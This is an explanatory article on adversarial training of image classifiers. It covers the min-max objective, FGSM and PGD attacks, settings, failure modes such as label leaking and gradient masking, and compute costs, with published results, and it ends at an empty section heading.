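# Adversarial training: how training on worst-case inputs works, what it costs, when to stop, and which attacks it covers

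## What adversarial training is and why it makes a model more robust

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. At each training step, a search looks for the small change to each input that hurts the model most. The model then learns from the altered inputs, with their correct labels, in place of the originals or alongside them. Researchers worked out the method on image classifiers, and developers now use versions of it on language models too. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, call it the de facto approach to training robust models. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists it as one of three kinds of defence that have proven resilient. The others are randomized smoothing, which takes a model's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, and formal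 verification, which tries to prove properties of a model's output.

### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns a score for each possible label. Its weights, written together as θ, determine those scores. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. It is close to zero when the model gives y a high probability and large when the model gives a high probability to another label. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

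With the weights held fixed, the same calculation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker who slightly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss gets an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the model misreads. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a carefully chosen pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, the same classifier labels the image "airliner" with 99% confidence.

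An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Such examples are older than deep learning. NIST dates early known attacks to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers demonstrated adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. It credits two groups, both in 2013, with finding an effective way to build them using gradient methods.

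The attacker's changes need limits, because without them the attacker could swap the pig for a photograph of an airliner. The perturbation set S contains the changes δ that the attacker may add to an input. Researchers usually define it by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit ε (epsilon) on that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice for small colour images, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. For example, an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change one of those values by 0.5,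 or all of them by about 0.009 each.

Neither norm measures how different two pictures look to a person. Rotating a picture by a few degrees doesn't change its meaning, but a small ℓ∞ limit rules the rotation out because it changes many pixel values by a lot. Norms became standard largely because they are simple to state and to compute with.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that most later work uses:

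min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the changed input, scored against the original input's label, which assumes that no change in S alters the right answer. The "max over δ in S" means choosing the allowed change that raises this loss most. Finding that change is the inner maximisation, the same problem an attacker solves. E is the average over inputs and labels, in practice over the training data. The "min over θ" is the outer minimisation, which adjusts the weights as in ordinary training, but to reduce the worst-case loss.

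In code this becomes a loop. Each pass takes a batch of training examples and, with the weights frozen, searches for a damaging δ for each example. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the changed inputs and updates the weights. The search starts again after each update, because the model has changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones. The gradient treats the changed inputs as fixed, although they were chosen to exploit the current model. Mądry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, which shows that following this gradient still lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the search finds an exact maximum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition in practice, so the researchers used the theorem as a guide and confirmed by experiment that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

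If the maximum loss over S is small for some input, no allowed change to that input does much damage, whichever algorithm the attacker uses to look for one. Training on a list of known attacks gives no such assurance. But the assurance covers only changes in S, and it holds only if the search found the true maximum. Any attack that a developer can run returns some δ with a high loss, which shows that the maximum is at least that high, but it could be higher.

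A model trained this way needs two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a weak one makes the model look more robust than it is. The two scores can differ greatly. Mądry and colleagues trained a small network without adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it reached 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. Adversarial training narrows the gap but does not close it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a strong standard set of attacks, they averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model scored 93.6% clean and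 75.28% robust.

### A case with an exact answer

Computing the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, but the linear case is simple enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows why training on worst-case inputs helps.

Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and a model that computes the weighted sum w·x and predicts its sign. The margin is y(w·x): positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the model is more confident. Logistic loss turns the margin into ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which falls as the margin grows. A change δ shifts the margin by y(w·δ). Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately, and the most that coordinate i can take off the margin is ε|wᵢ|, by moving the full distance ε in the bad direction. Adding these up gives a total reduction of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the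 weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

ln(1 + e^(−margin + ε‖w‖₁))

and the inner maximisation has disappeared from the problem.

Suppose w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.25. The margin is 2 − 1 = 1 and the loss is 0.31. The attacker lowers the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight, so the worst input is (0.75, 1.25). Its margin is 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25, which equals 1 − 0.25 × 3, and its loss is 0.58.

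Now let the model take one gradient step of size 1, either on the original input or on the worst-case one.

| | Weights | Clean margin | ‖w‖₁ | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, −1) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| After an ordinary step | (2.27, −0.73) | 1.54 | 3.00 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| After an adversarial step | (2.33, −0.45) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 1.18 | 0.27 |

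Part of the difference arises because the loss is steeper at the worst-case input, which makes the adversarial step longer. The more important difference is in the ‖w‖₁ column. The ordinary step adds as much to one weight as it takes off the size of the other, so ‖w‖₁ stays the same and an attacker can reduce the margin by as much as before. The adversarial step shrinks the second weight by more than it grows the first, so ‖w‖₁ falls. Adversarial training has to increase the margin while keeping ‖w‖₁ small, because each unit of ‖w‖₁ lets the attacker reduce the margin by ε.

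The damage is modest with two coordinates but grows large with hundreds. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is the source of this observation, which is central to the paper. If an input has n coordinates and the average weight has size m, the worst change shifts the score by εmn, although no coordinate moves by more than ε. Many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after the worst change with ε = 0.25. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its contributions mostly cancel. For a 784-pixel digit and weights of equal size, randomly signed changes of size ε typically shift the score by about √784 = 28 units of εm, compared with 784 for the worst case.

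Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues later corrected the scaling in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Designers normally start networks with smaller weights when there are more inputs, so the vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than in proportion to it.

For data that a linear model can separate even after the worst changes, Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training by gradient descent with any fixed step size turns the weights towards the robust max-margin direction, the one that leaves the largest worst-case margin. Ordinary training turns them towards the direction with the largest margin on the unchanged data. One of their examples has two points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), both labelled +1, with ε = ¼. The ordinary max-margin direction is proportional to (2, 1), and the robust one is (1, 0). The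 robust direction ignores the second coordinate, which carries some information about these points but which an attacker can reduce to zero for the first point. Scaled to unit length, the ordinary solution has a margin of 0.56 on clean data and 0.22 under attack, while the robust solution has 0.50 and 0.25.

That preference for few, dependable features resembles the effect of the Lasso, a regression method that penalises ‖w‖₁ and sets many weights to zero. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) note in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* that ℓ∞ adversarial training behaves like the Lasso in linear models. With an ℓ2 limit, the attacker instead reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂, and the method behaves like ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. In the worked example, the ℓ2 attacker would leave a margin of 0.44. In all these linear cases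 the min-max problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Adversarial training differs from adding a penalty on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that the ε‖w‖₁ term sits inside the loss. Once the margin comfortably exceeds that term, the loss is nearly flat and the term has little effect on the weights, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps shrinking them. They trained a network successfully on worst-case inputs with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was too strong and left the model with errors on more than 5% of its training set.

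The linear classifier is the simplest model whose worst-case input can be found exactly. *Exact Solutions of the Inner Optimization Problem of Adversarial Robustness* derives solutions for several other models, including two-layer networks, either as formulas or as smaller problems that a computer can solve easily. The worst-case input still can't be found exactly for the deep networks in common use.

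### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the solution for linear models to networks by treating the network as linear near the input. For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately the loss at x plus g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This has the same form as the linear problem, with g in place of the weights, so it has the same solution, which is to move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient.

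x + ε · sign(g)

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient computation. For a linear classifier it finds the exact worst case, and for a network it finds the worst case of the linear approximation, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. Training on FGSM examples therefore reduces the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, much as adversarial training of the linear model reduced ‖w‖₁. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this interpretation on CIFAR-10. They trained one set of networks on adversarial examples and another with an explicit penalty on the gradient's size, and the two sets were nearly equally vulnerable at any given accuracy.

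Researchers disagree about how far the approximation can be trusted. Modern networks are mostly piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial images lie across many linear pieces, with more of them along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This contradicts the assumption that a single piece covers the neighbourhood, but the gradient can still be useful because adjacent pieces can have roughly similar gradients. The size of the perturbation probably matters most. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the good agreement for attacks that changed pixels by at most 0.5% of their range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

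A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so the only defence is to choose the weights well. A network with a hidden layer can, in principle, be nearly flat around each training point and change steeply in between, though ordinary training does not encourage this. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that adversarial training makes most sense for models with enough capacity to learn that shape.

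Goodfellow and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration of adversarial training, on MNIST. Earlier work had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but each example needed its own slow optimisation. FGSM was fast enough to generate new examples at every step, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and changed inputs equal weight in the loss. At ε = 0.25, an ordinarily trained network got 89.4% of FGSM examples wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the kind of noise, so the gain came from how the changes were chosen rather than from variety in the data.

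Clean error fell too, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with a larger network. On harder image tasks, however, robust models usually lose clean accuracy. The 17.9% error rate was measured against the same attack used in training, and the model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues later found that at large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps where FGSM takes one.

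Anyone who wants to use the method therefore has to decide which attack to train on, how much computation to use, when to stop and how to test the result. The attack determines both the set S and how close the search gets to the true maximum. Each step of the search adds a forward and backward pass through the network for every training batch. The stopping point depends on which error the developer watches. In the larger MNIST network, the clean validation error had levelled off while the adversarial validation error was still changing, and Goodfellow and colleagues used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. NIST warns that the field has a long record of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and it recommends testing with attacks designed against the particular defence.

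## Choosing the attack to train on

Before training starts, the developer chooses the perturbation set S and then an algorithm for the inner maximisation. If S is wrong, the model learns to resist changes that no real attacker would make. A weak algorithm may leave the model vulnerable even to changes in S, and this won't be visible in the training loss.

The task limits how large ε can be, because the training objective assumes that no allowed change alters the right answer. Mądry and colleagues criticised an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so a good score at that size means only that the test attack was weak. In their own experiments, they used ε = 0.3 on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to pure black or white, and the now usual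 ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10, which is about 0.03 on the 0–1 scale.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent replaces the one full-size step of FGSM with several shorter steps, and computes a new gradient after each one. A single step is

δ ← Π_S( δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)) )

α is the step size, and ∇_δ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The projection Π_S replaces a point outside S with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ limit, this means clipping each value of δ to the range from −ε to +ε. For an ℓ2 limit, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is ε, and attackers then usually scale the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs. Mądry and colleagues preferred signs for ℓ∞ attacks because the distance moved then doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, which makes α easier to choose. The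 name "gradient descent" is a little misleading because the attack increases the loss, by descending the negative of the loss.

The full training loop puts this search inside ordinary training:

```
choose the limit ε, step size α, number of steps K and learning rate η
set the weights θ to random initial values

repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of images x with labels y

    # inner maximisation: keep θ frozen
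    δ ← a random value between −ε and +ε for every pixel
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
        δ ← clip every value of δ to [−ε, +ε]
        δ ← clip x + δ to valid brightness values, then subtract x

    # outer minimisation: treat δ as a constant
    G ← gradient of the batch's average loss L(θ, x + δ, y)
        with respect to θ
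    θ ← θ − η · G
```

With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2), an attack can move a pixel with brightness 120 on the 0–255 scale to anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start might put it at 123.

| | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 123 |
| Step 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| Step 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
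| Step 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
| Step 4 | + | 130 | 128 |
| Step 5 | − | 126 | 126 |
| Step 6 | − | 124 | 124 |
| Step 7 | + | 126 | 126 |

At step 5 the sign of the gradient flips, although this pixel has not moved since step 3. It flips because the other 3,071 values in the image have changed, and the effect of brightening one pixel depends on the rest. FGSM would have moved this pixel straight to 112 or 128 based on the first gradient, with no later correction. PGD can also stop inside the range, as it does here.

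### What each setting does, and how a bad choice shows

More steps bring the search closer to the true maximum, with diminishing returns. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) trained one network design on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of steps at ε = 8/255, then tested every model with the same, much stronger combination of attacks.

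| Steps in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 70.31% | 33.48% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 87.84% | 47.75% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 87.98% | 47.91% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 86.32% | 50.05% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 85.90% | 51.31% |

The second step adds 14 points of robust accuracy, and the last six steps together add half a point. That half point is not far above the noise, since ten repeats of the 10-step run varied by about 0.23 points.

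*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) points to one reason why training on attacks with very few steps works poorly. It measured how far the loss around each training image departs from a straight-line approximation. The departure was on the order of 0.1 in networks trained with four or more PGD steps, but on the order of 10 in those trained with one or two. When the loss curves that sharply, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a few brightness levels away. The two-step model in the table above still had 47.75% robust accuracy under strong attacks. But Gowal and colleagues warn that training with fewer than seven steps often produces gradient masking, where the model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the inputs that would fool it.

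The step size has to suit the number of steps. Seven steps of 2 cover a distance of 14, so a pixel that starts at one edge of a range 16 wide can almost reach the other. A common rule is to make the total distance somewhat larger than ε. That distance is 1.25ε in the runs with one to four steps in the table, 1.75ε in the CIFAR-10 attack of Mądry and colleagues, and about 1.3ε in their MNIST attack, which takes 40 steps of 0.01. If α is too small, the search stops while the loss is still rising, and a longer run of the same attack finds many more errors. Pixels jump from edge to edge when α is too large, and at α = 2ε every step carries every pixel to one end of its range, so the search visits only the corners of S.

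Attacks built for testing avoid the need to choose a fixed step size α by changing it as they run. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes Auto-PGD, which starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when the attack's progress meets certain conditions, and then resumes from the best point found. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that the popular combination of gradient signs and a constant step of about ε/10 was suboptimal on every dataset and model the team had tried over the previous year.

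A restart runs the whole search again from a new random point and keeps the most damaging result. An attack can need restarts even against a linear model, if the model has more than two classes. In an example from Gowal and colleagues' 2019 paper, the input is a single number. Moving it right raises the score of one wrong class, but never above that of the correct class, while moving it left raises the score of another wrong class enough to overtake the correct one. An attack that starts on the right keeps moving right and ends on a correctly classified input. A random start therefore succeeds half the time, and two starts succeed 75% of the time. Across a million random three-class linear models, PGD with two starts found an existing adversarial example in 96.16% of cases.

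Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch during training. Training passes over each image many times, and the attack starts from a new random point on every pass anyway.

The attack also needs a loss to maximize. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. An alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive exactly when the model is wrong. In the 2020 experiments, a network trained against a margin-loss attack did better than one trained against a cross-entropy attack under 40-step PGD with the margin loss, but worse under the stronger combination. Its robust accuracy was 54.72% under PGD and 48.79% under the combination, compared with 53.87% and 50.80% for the network trained against cross-entropy.

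Raising ε makes the task harder and lowers both clean and robust accuracy. *SORA* (2026) compared several fast training methods on CIFAR-10 at four values of ε. For N-FGSM, a one-step method with added noise, clean accuracy fell from 87.4% at ε = 4/255 to 61.2% at 16/255. Accuracy under 10-step PGD, apparently run at the same ε as training, fell from 66.4% to 29.2%. The robust accuracy of another method, MultiGrad, fell from 43.3% at 8/255 to 0.0% at 16/255, but clean accuracy alone would not have revealed this failure because it was still 74.9%.

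Training at a slightly higher limit than the one used in testing can improve robustness. When Gowal and colleagues (2020) trained their network at 9.6/255, its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by one point and its clean accuracy fell by about the same amount. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that networks trained on one-step attacks with a fixed ε became robust only to that exact ε. They therefore drew a new ε at random for each image, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale.

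Most of these mistakes don't show up in the training loss, because the training loop measures it with the same attack it trains on. They show up when a longer or different attack does far more damage than the training attack, provided that the second attack is strong enough. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a network trained on FGSM through catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse that single-step training is prone to. After the collapse, robust accuracy appeared to have risen to 86% when measured with three PGD steps of 2/255, but a 10-step attack broke the model. Three steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the limit of 8/255.

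### The experiment that established PGD training

In 2017, it was unclear whether training on a multi-step attack would work. Kurakin and colleagues had tried it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using PGD without the random start. Their models gained no robustness and lost clean accuracy, and the researchers suspected that they needed much larger models. In theory, training could also fail because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima within S, and a gradient search can stop at any of them. If some maxima are far higher than others, a model trained on the lower ones remains vulnerable to the higher ones.

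Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in each image's perturbation set and continuing every run until the loss levelled off. The runs reached many different maxima, which were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the straight line between maxima, so these were separate peaks. But for each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

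From this they conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any first-order attack, meaning any attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. A network robust to PGD should then be robust to all such attacks. Higher peaks in the loss might exist, but PGD had not found one in 100,000 starts, so another gradient-based attack probably wouldn't either. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if it resists attackers with limited computing time.

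They then trained on PGD examples alone, without clean images, and tested the networks against a range of attacks. Training used 40 PGD steps for the MNIST network and 7 for the CIFAR-10 network.

| Test attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
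| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | – |
| PGD with another loss (Carlini–Wagner) | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

No attack in the table does much better than a long run of PGD, as the conjecture predicts. On MNIST, the extra starts still lower accuracy by 2.5 points at 100 steps, even though the losses cluster tightly. This is probably because an image counts as misclassified if any of the 20 runs succeeds, so a small difference in loss matters for images close to the decision boundary.

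Mądry and colleagues released networks as a public challenge, which gave the conjecture a harder test. In 2019 Gowal and colleagues reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 88.21% with carefully tuned PGD, and the CIFAR-10 network's to 44.03% with a variant that targets each wrong class in turn. These accuracies are only one or two points below the original results, so the conjecture held up well for these two networks.

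It is much less safe as a general rule about defences. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the choice of loss can greatly change PGD's success rate, and that no single loss was reliable across the models tested. Switching between cross-entropy and another loss during a run always beat using either loss alone. A model's accuracy under one version of PGD is therefore an upper estimate of its accuracy under gradient attacks in general.

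The MNIST result probably overstates how well adversarial training works on other images. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters compare a pixel's brightness with a threshold, so changes to dark pixels that stay below the threshold don't affect their output. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argue that rounding each MNIST pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. But when Mądry and colleagues built the features of their trained network into models by hand, PGD fooled those models on every test image. Whether or not thresholding is enough on MNIST, it doesn't work on photographs, so the CIFAR-10 numbers are the better guide to how adversarial training performs elsewhere.

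### Why training on FGSM alone failed

Mądry and colleagues also trained the wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, at the same ε of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On 7-step PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones, but PGD fooled it every time. The problem fades at smaller ε because the loss is then close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

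Kurakin and colleagues had already seen a network classify adversarial images more accurately than clean ones on ImageNet, and called the effect label leaking. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so its simple, predictable pattern of changes carries information about that label, which a network can learn to use. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack, whose patterns are more varied, or a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label. They recommended the latter for training, in a form that pushes each image towards the class with the lowest predicted probability.

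Training on the least-likely-class attack stopped label leaking but left networks vulnerable to iterative attacks. One network trained on it scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on one-step adversarial images at ε = 8. Under an iterative version of the same attack, a network trained this way scored 3.0%, against 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also questions the explanation for label leaking. It reports label leaking even when the attack did not use the true label, and attributes it to a change in the gradients. After one-step training, a small move in the attack's direction could lower the loss instead of raising it.

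Tramèr and colleagues gave a general explanation of this failure. A model's weights determine both how well it classifies the altered images and what the alterations are, since the attack computes them from the model's gradient. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the model robust or by distorting the loss surface near each image, so that following the gradient produces altered images the model still classifies easily. They called this second outcome a degenerate minimum and compared it to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

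Several measurements on an ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained support this account. The one-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on this network, compared with 19% on an ordinary network of the same design. The trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, whereas they would have shrunk if the model had become flat around its inputs. Adversarial examples computed on the trained network were also less effective against other, undefended networks, so the attack itself had become worse.

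In the most telling test, Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack slightly. They first moved each pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, to get away from the distorted region around the image, and then took a gradient step of ε/2. With ε at 16 out of 256 brightness levels, this raised the trained network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so this network's gradient near the original image was a worse guide than a random direction.

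A random start does not fully fix one-step training. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the randomised one-step attack, and the network scored above 90% against that attack but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. Adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another, so these remain useful, and the model in training cannot weaken them. The examples for each batch come from either the current model or one of the fixed ones, chosen at random. On ImageNet this reduced the error rate under the worst of 20 transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% for one network design, and from 34.5% to 27.0% for a larger one. Error on clean images rose slightly, from 22.0% to 24.2% for the first design and from 19.8% to 20.2% for the larger one.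 The larger model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, where attackers could not access the models.

An attacker who has the weights of an ensemble-trained network can still beat it. Tramèr and colleagues found that iterative attacks and the randomised one-step attack worked about as well as before when computed on the network itself. Ensemble training removes the incentive to produce weak examples, but it still trains on one-step examples. Multi-step PGD deals with both problems, because several gradient steps from a random start are much less likely to produce weak examples than a single step from a known point.

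### The usual choice in 2025 and 2026

The standard training attack has changed little since 2017. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, use 10 PGD steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR images, the same settings as Gowal and colleagues in 2020. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses 7 steps of ε/5 at the same limit. The loss used with the attack has changed more. Many current methods, including the widely used TRADES, add a term that penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and the altered image, and search for the δ that makes this difference largest.

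Researchers also use multi-step PGD as the baseline for methods that need less compute. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reports 50.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for PGD training with averaged weights, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best single-step methods now come close to or slightly exceed that figure, but only with additions to plain FGSM training. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) warn in *Does simple trump complex?* that even a model trained on PGD examples may fail against other attacks.

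Developers use fewer attack steps when training on large images. Luo and colleagues use only two on ImageNet. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) had already used two for attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, after one-step training at that limit led to severe label leaking and gradient masking.

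## Computing cost, and cheaper methods that can collapse

PGD training is slow because each of the K attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update then needs one of each as well. If a forward and a backward pass together count as one pass, ordinary training makes one pass per weight update, and PGD training makes

K + 1

With seven attack steps, each update costs about 8 times as much as in ordinary training, and a 10-hour run takes about 80 hours.

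### What the passes cost in practice

Measured slowdowns are usually a little smaller than the formula predicts. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), training a wide network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes without an attack and 5,418 minutes with 7-step PGD, or 6.9 times as long. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (Goodwin, Brown and Helus, 2020) reports a factor of 7.4 for another network. One likely reason is that an attack step needs only the gradient for the input, so the software can skip the gradients for the weights. The gap between formula and measurement can be much larger, as in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025), where 10-step PGD took 4.1 times as long as ordinary training and the formula gives 11.

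On large datasets, even a small multiple of ordinary training time can mean days of computing. Shafahi and colleagues report that a 2019 ImageNet run by Xie and colleagues used 30 attack steps and 128 V100 GPUs, and took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized image network, on ImageNet with two attack steps, which took 10,435 minutes, or just over a week, on a workstation with four P100 GPUs. At the same speed per pass, seven steps would have taken about 19 days.

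More GPUs shorten training time but don't reduce the total computation. For a subset of about 258,000 ImageNet images, Goodwin and colleagues report 127.5 hours for 7-step PGD training on two V100 GPUs, compared with 17.7 hours for ordinary training. Using eight GPUs cut the PGD training time to 38.8 hours, but total GPU time rose from 255 to 310 hours. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which used Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, PGD training took 7.9 hours and FGSM training took 2.3 hours.

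### Free adversarial training

A backward pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers, computing the weight gradients on the way. Continuing it as far as the input costs little extra. Shafahi and colleagues used this to get both gradients from a single pass, in a method they called free adversarial training:

1. Take a batch of images and add the perturbation δ left over from the previous batch.
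2. Make one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the input.
3. Update the weights with the first gradient. Move δ by ε in the direction of the sign of the second, and clip it to the range from −ε to +ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the same batch until it has had m updates, then move to the next batch.

Each image receives m attack steps in a row, as in PGD, but the weights change between steps. To keep the total number of weight updates the same as in ordinary training, Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs, or passes through the training set, by m. Each image therefore appears in fewer epochs, and large values of m lower the network's clean accuracy.

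| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched the robustness of 7-step PGD in about a seventh of the time. On ImageNet, against attacks of up to 4 brightness steps out of 255, a free-trained ResNet-50 reached only 31.8% robust accuracy, while two-step PGD reached 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. Shafahi and colleagues nearly closed this gap with a larger network, but it took 2.4 times as long to train as the smaller one, which used up more than half of the time saved.

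### Fast adversarial training

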